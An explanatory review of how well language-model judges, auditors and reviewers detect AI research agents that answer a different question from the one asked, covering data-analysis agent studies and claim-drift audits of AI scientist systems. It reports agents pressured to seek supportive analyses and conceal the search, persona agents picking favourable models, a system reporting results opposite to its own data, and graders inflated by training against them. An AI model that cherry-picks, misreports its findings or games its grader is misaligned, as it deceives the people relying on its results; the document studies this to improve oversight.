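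answer relevancy = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

where q is the original question, qᵢ is the i-th generated question and sim is their cosine similarity. To calculate it, software turns each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Identical questions score 1.

RAGAS reports that its relevance score picked the same answer as human annotators in 78% of pairs in which one answer was more relevant. The less relevant answers came from a model that was asked to answer incompletely, so the test covered omissions but not answers to a different question.

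In the aspirin example, the original question is "Does daily aspirin prevent heart attacks in adults with no history of heart disease?" From the drifted report, the model infers the same question with "a history" in place of "no history". Only one short word differs, so the two questions' embeddings are likely to be very similar. Suppose the model infers three such questions, with similarities to the original of 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, which average to a score of 0.96. A sound report might lead the model to infer "Should healthy people take aspirin every day to protect their hearts?", with a similarity of 0.88. The drifted report would then score higher than the sound one. The change of population matters because doctors routinely prescribe aspirin after a heart attack, while in healthy people the risk of bleeding can outweigh the benefit.

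The inferred question is still useful, because the fault lies in how it was compared with the brief. A judge that compared the two part by part, as in the table, would have a good chance of noticing the change.

### Does the judge agree on which plan fits the question?

The closest expert test of the direct design uses research plans instead of finished reports. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write plans for given research goals. They recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare its plans with those of the untrained model. Three experts and three language models judged each of 100 pairs, with the experts allotted 45 minutes per pair.

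Experts chose which plan was better overall and which better addressed all the requirements in the research goal, including its constraints and preferences. The table compares each model's choices with those of the majority of experts.

| Judge | Overall preference | Kappa | Addresses requirements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 | 83.6% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 | 83.8% | 0.26 |
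| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50.0% | 0.08 | 78.0% | −0.09 |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 | not reported | not reported |

The judges' 78–84% agreement with the experts on requirements is little better than a program would achieve by always choosing the trained model's plan, because the experts preferred that plan on this criterion about 77% of the time. Claude agreed with the experts about as often as such a program would, so its kappa is close to zero. Gemini and GPT-5 did only slightly better.

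Pooling the three judges' votes gave a kappa of 0.30, lower than GPT-5's alone, although with 100 pairs the margins of error are wide and overlap. Pooling is most useful when judges are about equally good and make different mistakes, but Claude was much weaker than the other two.

The experts did not agree closely with each other either. They preferred the trained model's plan overall in 70% of comparisons. If each had voted independently with that probability, all three would have agreed on 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%, of the pairs. They were unanimous on 33, choosing the trained model's plan in 31 and the original model's in two. Tied scores may have lowered this number, but it suggests that much of the low kappa arises because the comparison is difficult. Goel and colleagues call the individual verdicts noisy and rely on the totals.

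A comparison also can't establish that either plan answers the question. If both have drifted, one of them still wins.

### False alarms

The experts and judges also marked whether each plan satisfied each item on a rubric. These marks give the kind of pass-or-fail verdict a drift check needs, which a choice between two plans does not. The judges agreed with the experts 89–98% of the time when the experts marked an item as failed, but only 22–49% of the time when they marked it as satisfied.

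The number of false alarms depends on how often the experts pass an item. For the trained model's plans, the published agreement figures imply that a majority of experts passed about 84% of items. The pooled judges caught 96.8% of the failures and accepted 34.9% of the passes. For every 1,000 items, this gives roughly the following results.

| | Judges fail | Judges pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
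| Experts fail | 155 | 5 | 160 |
| Experts pass | 547 | 293 | 840 |
| Total | 702 | 298 | 1,000 |

Recall is 97%, but precision is only 22%, as the experts agreed with just 155 of the judges' 702 alarms. A pass from these judges is much more informative, because the experts agreed with 293 of the 298 passes.

Suppose a judge with the same error rates checked 200 reports, of which 10 had drifted. It would flag about 10 drifted reports and 124 sound ones. A person could skip the 66 reports it cleared but would still have to check the flagged two thirds, because only about one in 13 of those would have drifted.

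Some of the alarms may count as false only because the experts were lenient. Goel and colleagues observed that the experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all, even imperfectly. The team's automated grading fails an item if the relevant part of the plan breaks any of seven guidelines, such as being well justified and cost-efficient. A judge that follows this rule will fail many items that a lenient reader passes. For a drift check, the lenient standard is closer to the right one, because a plan that addresses the right question badly has not drifted.

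The judges scored both models much lower than the experts did, but both groups scored the trained model higher than the original. The experts' average pass rate was 79.8% for the trained model and 73.8% for the original. The pooled judges' rates, calculated from their error rates, were about 30% and 25%. Such a judge may be good enough to compare two systems but still be unreliable for deciding whether a particular report is acceptable.

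Some judges are too lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels, and its scores averaged 0.17 too high on a 0-to-1 scale. Goel and colleagues found that small models graded too leniently until they were prompted to list a plan's weaknesses first. Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient depends on the model, the prompt and the material, so a team has to measure both error rates for the judge it uses.

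### What expert guidance adds

Telling a judge what an expert would look for can improve it. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with five language models and 45 reports, each rated by two specialists in its subject. They gave the judges progressively more help and measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level, but it can handle several graders and numerical scores.

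| What the judges received | Alpha among the judges | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall assessment | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus general dimensions of quality | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus detailed rubric items | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| The same, plus expert guidance for the task | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The two specialists' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with each other, and the judges with guidance came fairly close to that level of agreement. The judges' consistency (alpha) was 0.46 with no rubric, fell to 0.33 with detailed criteria alone, and rose to 0.55 with guidance, so part of that rise only recovered the earlier loss. Detailed criteria alone also hardly changed the judges' correlation with the experts.

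The rubric's 101 items apply to all 50 of the benchmark's tasks, so none is specific to the central question of a particular brief. The guidance is written separately for each task. A specialist turned a difficult exam question into a brief for a report, removed anything that gave away the answer, and listed what an adequate report should contain as statements a judge could check. A second specialist reviewed the list. The first specialist wrote both the brief and the guidance, and so knew what question the brief was meant to pose.

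Han and colleagues reported figures only for the reports' overall quality and did not test how much of the improvement concerned whether the reports answered the question. Specialists also have to spend time on guidance for every new brief, although a few lines from the person who asked the question may provide some of the same benefit for a one-off report.

Their benchmark scores "request fulfilment" separately, using GPT-5.2 as the judge. Most systems scored between 4 and 5.5 out of 10, compared with 7 to 8 for format and style. Deep-research agents did especially badly on scope because their reports often did not state what they covered, left out or assumed. Scoring scope comes close to measuring whether an agent changed the question without saying so, although a report can answer the right question without stating its scope.

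Searching the web also seemed to make reports fit the request less well. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5.08 for request fulfilment when it reasoned without searching, 4.57 when it could search and 4.51 as a deep-research agent. Qwen3-235B fell from 5.03 to 4.22 with search, but GPT-5.2 barely changed. Han and colleagues suggest that adding a lot of outside material can blur the definition of the problem. If so, agents may drift towards whatever their sources discuss, but a language model's scores on 50 tasks are weak evidence for that.

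### Judges that agree with each other

When experts are too expensive, researchers often compare language-model judges with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade reports by three research agents on ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research with rubrics written by experienced researchers. The models gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.53. The study did not compare these verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same reports. The table shows the weighted share of criteria each agent met according to each judge, including the original benchmark's judge.

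| Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 69.2% | 81.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 62.0% | 77.1% | 70.3% |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 57.9% | 61.8% | 44.1% |

Both newer judges ranked Gemini's agent first, while the original judge had put OpenAI's slightly ahead. Gemini's agent led OpenAI's by a statistically significant margin with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). The scores also depended on the judge, so a team that required 70% would accept OpenAI's agent with Gemini 3 Flash and reject it with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

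The two newer judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or depth of coverage. Checking whether a conclusion answers a question is probably closer to critical analysis.

Agreement between judges can also overstate their agreement with people. In Goel and colleagues' study, pairs of judges agreed on whether plans satisfied rubric items with a kappa of about 0.37 to 0.42, but their kappas against the experts were only 0.10 to 0.25. The comparison is rough because the kappas between judges cover plans from many more models. But all three judges were stricter than the experts, and a shared tendency like this raises agreement among judges without making them more accurate.

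The judges in that study agreed with one another more closely on whether the plan handled everything the item asked for, which is more encouraging for drift checks. Their agreement on that question was about 0.57–0.63, compared with below 0.35 on whether the plan had overlooked flaws or lacked a good rationale. Models seem to judge whether something is present more consistently than how good it is, which is a reason to ask about each part of the question separately.

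A judge may also become less reliable once developers train against it. Goel and colleagues used a copy of the original model as the grader during training. Its scores kept rising throughout, but after about 120 steps a stronger model's scores stopped rising with them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's scores. A judge's agreement with experts on one version of an agent may therefore not hold for a version trained against that judge.

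### Concrete criteria give higher agreement

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement with people in a conventional test. Its benchmark checks how much subject knowledge a report covers. The paper compares three judges with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a macro F1 of 0.893 with two possible verdicts and 0.806 with three.

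The same model scored only 0.72–0.76 with two verdicts on ResearchRubrics, so the difference must come from the material or the labels. DRBench Pro's criteria are much more concrete. Software generated them from links between Wikipedia articles, and each is met if the report states a particular fact. For example, one criterion for a report on the history of roguelike video games is that it says *Rogue* inspired *Hack*. A judge only has to find that statement or a paraphrase. The labels may also have raised the score, because human reviewers are more likely to agree with a model's verdict if they see it before making their own.

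A judge can be very accurate on such criteria and still miss drift. The roguelike brief calls for an explanation of how technical limits and cultural influences interacted and why certain features lasted so long. A report that only listed the right facts could meet many of the criteria without giving that explanation. Conversely, the report by OpenAI's o3 agent failed a criterion because it did not mention that games can generate worlds from predefined seed values, a detail that Huang and colleagues call an optional technical extension. The agents never see the criteria, and even the best system covers only 57% of the material by the benchmark's main measure, so a low score is weak evidence that a report answered the wrong question.

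How a team combines verdicts can matter as much as the verdicts. Three experts independently rated 72 reports for breadth, depth and overall quality. Huang and colleagues ranked the reports by the number of criteria each met, and these rankings had an average correlation of 0.60 with the experts' rankings for overall quality. Using the same verdicts, a formula that accounted for how the facts were connected raised the average correlation to 0.83.

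The model that writes the criteria may also influence the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 generated the benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 came first by a clear margin. On ten tasks that Huang and colleagues rebuilt with Kimi K2.6, Claude still had the highest average score, but its average rank among four models fell from 1.2 to 1.8, just ahead of Grok 4.5 at 1.9. Ten tasks are too few to show that the choice of model biased the ranking, but using different model families to write the report and the criteria for judging it would be safer.

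### Asking people to approve the judge's verdict

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *A Tale of Two Graphs*. To check the judge they had used, they took five reports by DualGraph, the deep-research agent they built, and five by OpenAI's agent, with 254 graded criteria in all. Five annotators read each report and a reference report, saw the judge's score and reasoning for each criterion, and marked them as reasonable or unreasonable. All five approved the judge's verdict on 225 criteria (88.6%), and 97.5% of the 1,270 individual responses were "reasonable".

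These figures are not comparable with the others because the annotators never gave scores of their own. Someone who would have given a report 5 out of 10 may well find a 7 reasonable, particularly after reading an argument for it. Annotators could therefore approve most of the verdicts of two judges that disagreed, whereas an expert's blind score can match at most one of two different scores.

Seeing the judge's reasoning first also influences what people look for. If the judge praises a report on aspirin for its clear account of the trials, an annotator will probably check whether the account is clear, while one who started with the brief might notice that the trials enrolled the wrong patients. This matters especially for question drift, because the judge's explanation can be completely accurate without mentioning that the question has changed.

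Shi and colleagues also report near-perfect agreement among the annotators, at 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that stays high when almost everyone gives the same answer. However, the annotators almost never objected to the same verdict. Their 32 objections were spread over 29 criteria, so on at least 26 of those criteria only one of the five annotators objected. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several graders, is between 0.02 and 0.07 when calculated from the published counts, depending on how the objections were distributed.

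The low kappa means that the study provides almost no evidence that its annotators could recognise a bad verdict. It does not mean the judge was wrong, because kappa is often low when nearly all responses are the same. A simple control would be to replace some of the judge's verdicts with deliberately wrong ones and count how many the annotators reject. Having the annotators score the reports before seeing the judge's scores would be even better.

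The 88.6% covers a report's comprehensiveness, insight, readability and instruction following. Only instruction following is close to question drift, and Shi and colleagues give no separate figure for it.

### Planting a changed question

All these comparisons used unaltered plans or reports, and the graders did not label which had drifted, so the results can't be used to measure a judge's recall for question drift. To measure it, a team needs reports whose drift is already known, which it can create with little work by changing the brief instead of the report.

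The team would start with, say, 100 reports that experts agree answer their briefs. For each report, it would write a second brief that differs in one part, such as the population, the outcome or the comparison. The judge would check each report against both briefs separately, without knowing which was the original. It should pass the report with the original brief and flag it with the altered one. A judge with the error rates in Goel and colleagues' study would correctly flag about 97 of the altered pairs, but would also wrongly flag about 65 of the original ones.

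This design would also show which kinds of change a judge overlooks. The RAGAS score might detect a change from heart attacks to headaches but not the change from "no history" to "a history". The experts would need to confirm that each altered brief requires a different answer, since a report may legitimately cover both versions. Real drift can be harder to spot than planted drift, because an agent that has changed the question often writes an introduction that makes the new question look like the original.

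Aletheia's 63 correct proofs, 50 of which answered an unintended question, are a small set of naturally occurring examples from mathematics. A language-model judge could try to sort them without seeing the experts' verdicts. A judge that flagged every proof would have 100% recall and 79% precision, so the result would depend mainly on how many of the other 13 it left unflagged.

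## Data analysis: checking that the number reported is the number asked for

When the answer to a question is a number, the asker can specify the estimand (the quantity to be estimated) in advance, and a checker can see whether the reported number estimates that quantity. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tried this in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, running AI agents 4,946 times on three datasets, each with a plain-language hypothesis and a set quantity to report.

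| Dataset | Hypothesis | Quantity to report |
|---|---|---|
| Football referees | Referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones | Adjusted difference in the risk of a red card |
| A randomised trial of AI coding tools | AI assistance makes coding tasks take longer | Ratio of average times with and without AI |
| A long-running US election survey | People who watch more national TV news show a tighter link between their ideology and their policy positions | Regression coefficient of news exposure on the mismatch between the two |

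The football data came from an earlier project in which 29 human teams tested the same hypothesis. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. If one team reports an odds ratio and another a difference in risk, their numbers will differ even if they agree about the referees. Specifying which quantity to report removes this source of disagreement. The agents still chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for, which model to fit and how to calculate the uncertainty.

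Bertran and colleagues used four models from 2025 and five versions of the instructions. One version was neutral, one told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false, and one told it to assume the hypothesis was true. The other two told it to search for the most supportive analysis it could defend, and the stronger one also told it not to mention the search in the report.

### An auditor that reads the whole run

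Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the runs, acting as a critical journal reviewer. It received the full run record, including the code, its output and the final report. It scored each run from 0 to 10 on 13 dimensions (the printed prompt lists only 12) and gave one of four verdicts: compliant, minor issues, major issues or noncompliant.

One dimension was estimand alignment. A run scored 0 if it ignored the specified estimand or used the wrong one, 5 if it was partly aligned or ambiguous, and 10 if its estimand was correct and explicitly defined. Another dimension was whether the agent had built the main variables exactly as specified. Most of the others, such as diagnostics, robustness checks and clear writing, concerned the quality of the analysis, and an agent could do well on them while estimating the wrong quantity. The prompt did not require the auditor to reject a run with a low score for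 estimand alignment.

A run passed if its verdict was "compliant" or "minor issues" and its report contained an estimate, a confidence interval, a p-value and a decision on the hypothesis. 3,303 runs passed and 1,643 (33%) failed.

| Model | Rejected, neutral instructions | Rejected, strongest pressure to confirm | Rejected, all instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 48% | 18% |
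| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 84% | 48% |

The reasons included invented results, misaligned estimands and missing measures of uncertainty, but Bertran and colleagues do not count the rejections for each reason. For the two Qwen models, they attribute 38% of exclusions to truncated reports and 42% to misidentified variables. A truncated report is only incomplete, but misidentifying a variable can cause question drift. If an agent uses the wrong column for news exposure, for example, its coefficient describes something other than news. The 33% therefore covers many kinds of failure and is not a rate of drift.

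Bertran and colleagues describe the auditor as distinct from the analyst models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears in both roles. The low rejection rate for its analyses may mean that it was the best analyst, or that as auditor it was lenient towards work like its own. It rejected nearly half of its own runs under the strongest pressure to confirm, so any leniency was limited.

There is little evidence that the auditor's verdicts were right. Two of the paper's authors reviewed a subset of runs by hand and found "no major disagreements" that would change the study's conclusions. They do not give the size of the subset or a measure of agreement, so readers cannot calculate the auditor's precision or recall.

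The team reports that in fewer than 1% of analyses, the agent confused the direction of the result, which reversed the answer to the question. For instance, it declared the hypothesis supported when the estimate had the opposite sign. The auditor did not catch these errors consistently, although it was prompted to check the direction. The team fixed them with a simple program that compared the sign of the estimate with the hypothesis.

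### Passing runs with opposite conclusions

Even among the runs that passed, conclusions depended heavily on the instructions. Agents pushed hardest to confirm the hypothesis supported it more often than sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the coding trial.

The choices behind these gaps suggest that the estimand was less fixed than it seemed. On the survey, sceptical agents mostly used survey weights, which make the respondents represent the electorate. Agents under pressure tended to leave the weights out, and an unweighted coefficient describes only the people who responded. On the coding trial, agents under pressure removed outliers much more often, so their ratio may leave out the tasks that took unusually long. Both choices can change the population, which is part of the estimand. However, an analyst who removes a time as a recording error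 is still trying to measure the original population. In the football case, sceptical agents often adjusted standard errors for repeated observations of the same player, which changes the uncertainty but not the quantity being estimated.

### Agents with opposing beliefs

In the main experiment of *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) left the estimand open. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas. One immigration persona wanted much tougher laws and believed that immigration undermines support for welfare, and the other wanted looser laws and believed it does not. They gave both the same instruction to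 analyse the data rigorously, and told neither to look for a particular result.

Each agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see its earlier results. It then chose one of the 100 models to report. With 20 agents for each persona, this produced 160 reported analyses.

The two personas' average estimates of immigration's effect on welfare support differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. Human research teams with opposing views who analyzed the same data differed by 0.028. The two sets of agents obtained nearly identical results in the first round. The gap widened as they explored different models, and again when they chose which one to report.

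### What the reviewers were asked

An AI reviewer (GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex software) then judged all 160 analyses, and people with PhD-level statistical training judged 40 of them. Both decided whether an analysis contained an error serious enough that its estimate should not be trusted as an answer to the research question. They saw the question, a description of the data and a summary of the reported model, but not the other 99 models or the persona.

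The AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Another agent had already checked each one and corrected its statistical inference where necessary, so this is not the pass rate for the agents' unaided work. The pass rates for opposing personas did not differ significantly on any of the four questions. With 20 analyses on each side, the test could detect only a large difference. But the p-values were all above 0.48, so the observed differences must have been small.

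Three reviewers judged each of the 40 analyses. Thirty-one analyses (78%) got a pass from at least two reviewers, and the average reviewer passed 69%. If each reviewer had passed 69% at random, about 77% of the analyses, or 31 of 40, would still have got at least two passes, so these figures do not show that the reviewers recognised the same analyses as sound. Their agreement was 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, which implies that two reviewers gave the same verdict on roughly 60% of analyses, compared with 57% for random votes at that pass rate.

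The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, while a program that passed every analysis would have agreed on 31. The published AC1 for this comparison, 0.52, is consistent with the AI reviewer failing four of the nine analyses that the majority failed and seven of the 31 that the majority passed. This breakdown is uncertain because it implies a pass rate of 73% in this sample, well below the AI reviewer's overall 86%. The human reviewers hardly agreed with one another, so the comparison is weak evidence of who was right.

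### Two specifications, two questions

Miao and colleagues print two of the immigration summaries that reviewers saw, without their verdicts. Both use standard methods, but they measure different things.

| | First specification | Second specification |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Support for the government providing jobs | Average support across six areas, including jobs, health care and housing |
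| Exposure | Immigrants' share of the population | Immigrants' share of the population |
| Comparison | Mainly between countries | Changes within each country over time |
| Surveys | 2006 and 2016 | 1985, 1996 and 2006 |
| Countries | 35 | 32 |
| Data analysed | 58,270 individual responses | 55 country-year averages |

The comparison matters as much as the outcome. Only the second specification includes "country fixed effects", which remove stable differences between countries. Including them can reverse the answer even when the outcome is the same, as an example with two invented countries shows.

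| | Immigrants, first survey | Support, first survey | Immigrants, second survey | Support, second survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5% | 60% | 6% | 59% |
| Country B | 15% | 70% | 20% | 65% |

Two correct calculations on these data give opposite results. In both surveys, the country with more immigrants has more support for welfare, so comparing the countries gives a positive result. Between the surveys, the immigrant share rose by one point in A and support fell by one point, while in B the share rose by five points and support fell by five. Comparing these changes gives a negative result, with support falling by one point for each point the immigrant share rises.

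A researcher who wants to know whether high-immigration countries have weaker support for welfare needs a comparison between countries, while a minister who wants to know what would happen if immigration rose needs something closer to a comparison of each country with itself over time. In the agents' analyses, comparisons that pooled all countries tended towards positive results, and those with country fixed effects tended towards negative ones.

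### Weak audit or open question?

The brief left a lot open. Its question was how immigration affects public support for social welfare programmes, and it listed six outcomes and several measures of immigration, with instructions to try different ones. An agent that reported only on jobs was still following the brief. The reviewers' instructions described a different defensible measure, sample or model as "a different reasonable analysis, not a mistake", so even a reviewer who followed them perfectly would pass two sound analyses of different quantities.

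*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) is a cleaner example because its agents had no personas. Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same trading records for a large stock-market fund and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both can be true if the share price rises. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates, and agents using the same measure got almost the same number.

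Written feedback from AI reviewers did not resolve the disagreement. Afterwards, about as many agents moved away from the middle estimate for volume as towards it. A reviewer can't tell whether volume should be measured in dollars or shares unless the asker has said so, which would have taken one more word in the brief.

Bertran and colleagues also found that more detailed instructions help. In a separate test, they gave agents the documented method of one of the human teams that had analysed the football data, and let them depart from it if they saw good reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around that team's original figure. This may partly be because the agents copied the method they were shown, but a person who specifies a method wants the agent to follow it.

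However, the openness of the question cannot explain all of the divergence. Miao and colleagues reran the immigration experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship with attitudes on average. The true answer to every version of the question was now zero, so the gap between personas should have disappeared if they had diverged only by correctly answering different questions. The gap shrank to 0.008 but remained highly significant. The agents were selecting chance patterns that fitted their personas' beliefs, and the analyses still passed review.

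The gap between personas remained even when the team specified the outcome and exposure in advance, requiring every agent to report the average effect of the immigrant share on a combined welfare score. The agents could still choose the countries, years, control variables and statistical model, and some of these choices also affect the estimand. But the personas tended to make the choices that benefited them, which is difficult to explain by an ambiguous question alone.

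The reviewers had little chance of detecting this selection, because a summary of the chosen model does not reveal it. Trying 100 models and reporting the most favorable one resembles choosing a trial's primary outcome after seeing the results. The brief was open to interpretation, and the agent chose an interpretation only after seeing the answer each one gave.

The reviewers also worked from a different version of the question. The agents' brief defined the effect as the change in support when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point, for example from 10% to 11%. This is close to an estimand, and it concerns the "stock" of immigrants, meaning the share of residents born abroad. Some agents instead used the "flow", or net migration over a period. Stock measures tended strongly to give negative results and flow measures positive ones, and pro-immigration agents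 were more likely to use flows. The reviewers' instructions omitted the one-point definition and listed both kinds of measure as acceptable. A reviewer who had the original definition could have objected that a flow does not fit it, although the brief was itself inconsistent because it also offered flow measures.

A stricter audit can also reject work that ordinary reviewers accept. Gao and Xiao had an AI validator grade 1,857 analytic options for ten papers from a leading management journal, and it rated 281 of the options invalid. In three of the papers, the invalid options included a choice the researchers had made in their main analysis. One team had selected a subsample using something measured after the treatment began, which can change both the population and the comparison. These are a model's judgements, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating them as verdicts on the papers.

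Both explanations are therefore partly right. The ambiguous brief explains why sound analyses could measure different quantities, and the limited audit explains why nobody noticed that agents had chosen among those quantities based on the results they gave. A pass in Miao and colleagues' review means that a reviewer found the method defensible, but it is almost no evidence that the number is the one the asker wanted. To check that, an auditor would need to write down the exact quantity each analysis estimates and have the asker confirm that it is the right one, separately from judging the method.

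*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) proposes auditing the individual choices in an analysis instead of giving the whole analysis a single pass or fail. The software uses language models to extract the choices from many agents' code and reports, groups those that answer the same analytical question, and links each one to the lines of code that implement it. It also identifies "silent decisions", which appear in the code but not in the report. For a question about immigration, a person could see which analyses used stocks and which used flows, and reject one group without rereading every analysis, but would still have to know which measure the asker meant.

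Miao and colleagues propose comparing the reported result with the results of many other analyses of the same data. They pooled 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed AI review, at a cost of about $100, and defined an "m-value" for any reported result:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below it) and (share at or above it)

If 1.5% of analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, m is 0.03. A low value is a sign that someone may have picked an extreme analysis. But the pool includes analyses of different quantities, so an analysis of flows chosen in good faith could look extreme if most of the others are about stocks. If most agents misread the question in the same way, their wrong answer will have a high m-value, so the m-value won't reveal the mistake.

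## AI research systems: checking claims against the run's records

A system that carries out a whole research project leaves a run record, which can include the sources it read, each version of its design, its code and its results. An auditor can then compare the report's claims with the work behind them. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for four systems, including their own, XCIENTIST, to look for claim drift, where a claim does not match the evidence for it.

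### Three relations behind a claim

The audit checks up to three relations for each claim:

- **Source to idea:** the source cited for a design choice contains the finding attributed to it, under the same conditions.
- **Idea to implementation:** the method named in the claim is the one the system built and ran.
- **Experiment to claim:** the completed experiments support the claim at its stated scope and certainty.

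In one run, AI Scientist v2 proposed a plug-in for an existing model, but its code replaced the entire model. The new model's score therefore can't be used to judge whether the plug-in works.

The four systems worked on the same three tasks: a memory for language-model agents, traffic forecasting, and neural networks that solve heat equations. A language model extracted the main conclusions from each system's final documents, leaving out plans, hypotheses and withdrawn claims. It retrieved the relevant sources, code and results, and judged each relation that a claim required. A claim is "supported" if the records confirm the relation, "drifted" if they show that it fails, and "unverifiable" if they are too incomplete to decide. A report that repeated its own claim did not count as evidence. Software checked that the quoted evidence existed and recalculated the numbers.

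For each task and relation, the audit claim drift rate is

rate = (drifted + unverifiable) / all claims that require the relation

XCIENTIST's rates ranged from 3.6% to 16.7%, and those of the other three systems from 10% to 100%. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine combinations of task and relation.

### A rate of 100% with no confirmed mismatch

The formula counts a missing record in the same way as a false claim, so the rate means little without the separate counts.

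| System, task and relation | Drifted | Unverifiable | All claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternAgent-1.5, memory, idea to implementation | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
| XCIENTIST, traffic, experiment to claim | 1 | 0 | 28 | 3.6% |
| XCIENTIST, traffic, source to idea | 0 | 6 | 36 | 16.7% |
| AI Scientist v2, traffic, experiment to claim | 2 | 1 | 18 | 16.7% |

InternAgent-1.5 had no confirmed mismatches but got the worst possible rate because the auditor could not verify any of its 16 claims. XCIENTIST's best rate, 3.6%, comes entirely from a confirmed mismatch. One of the two 16.7% rates comes only from missing evidence, while the other comes mostly from confirmed mismatches.

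The published counts, summed across all tasks and relations, show how much of XCIENTIST's lead came from better records. These totals count checks rather than distinct claims, because a claim can appear under more than one relation.

| System | Checks | Drifted | Unverifiable | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 | 51% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 | 64% |
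| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 | 48% |
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 | 8% |

EvoScientist's combined rate is more than six times XCIENTIST's, but confirmed mismatches were about equally rare in both. The similar mismatch rates don't prove that EvoScientist's claims were just as accurate, because an auditor can't confirm a mismatch without records.

Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-6 Astra search more widely, including on the web, and reassess all 198 unverifiable cases, which had counted against the systems only for lack of evidence. It classified 135 (about two thirds) as supported and 35 as drifted, and could not resolve the other 28. When the newly drifted cases are added to the original ones, XCIENTIST still has the lowest drift rate, at about 1%, compared with between 8% and 19% for the others.

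A count of drifted claims also doesn't measure how serious each one is. AI Scientist v2 reported that a training technique helped slightly on one heat problem and hurt performance on two others, when its own results showed the reverse. That counts as one drifted claim, and so does XCIENTIST's report that its method cut forecasting errors by 1.06–1.75%, when the recalculated range was 1.05–1.76%.

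### The human review and its limits

Human reviewers rechecked 20 of the audit's verdicts and kept 14 of them.

| Automated verdict | Cases | Reviewers agreed | Reviewers changed it to "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Drifted | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Unverifiable | 10 | 5 | 5 |

In the five unverifiable cases that changed, the reviewers found run logs or results that the automated auditor had lacked. The other change concerned a sentence in which EvoScientist cited several traffic-forecasting studies as the motivation for its design. The automated auditor had flagged the sentence for crediting the studies with too much, but the reviewers read it as a general acknowledgement of them as a group. EvoScientist's only drifted claim in the original audit, its one confirmed mismatch, concerned the same task and relation, so it may well be the claim the reviewers overturned.

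Twenty cases are too few to establish the audit's error rate, and they are not representative. A quarter of them were drifted, compared with 17 of 706 in the full audit. Only five were supported, so the review shows almost nothing about how much drift the audit missed. The 70% agreement also doesn't measure how often people and the model reach the same verdict on the same evidence, because the people could look for more evidence.

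A larger problem is that XCIENTIST's developers designed the audit. They built their system to preserve the links between sources, designs, code and results, then used a measure that counts a missing link as a failure. Preserving those links helps anyone checking the work, but the measure was likely to favour XCIENTIST. The team also had to adapt the other systems' records to the audit's format. Each system was audited on its own claims, which differed in content, and XCIENTIST's selected idea documents could add claims about the literature.

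Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which records were available. They say XCIENTIST's main advantage is that it makes claims easier to check, which is a fair reading of the counts. An independent auditor would need equally complete records from all four systems to compare how accurate their claims are.

### How a report can pass and still miss the question

None of the three relations involves the brief. The audit compares each claim with the version of the design it belongs to, and doesn't count a documented revision as claim drift if the system updates its method description and conclusions to match. This rule is sensible because researchers should change their plans when the evidence calls for it. But a system can also change the question and still pass the audit, as long as it documents the change in its design files and applies it consistently.

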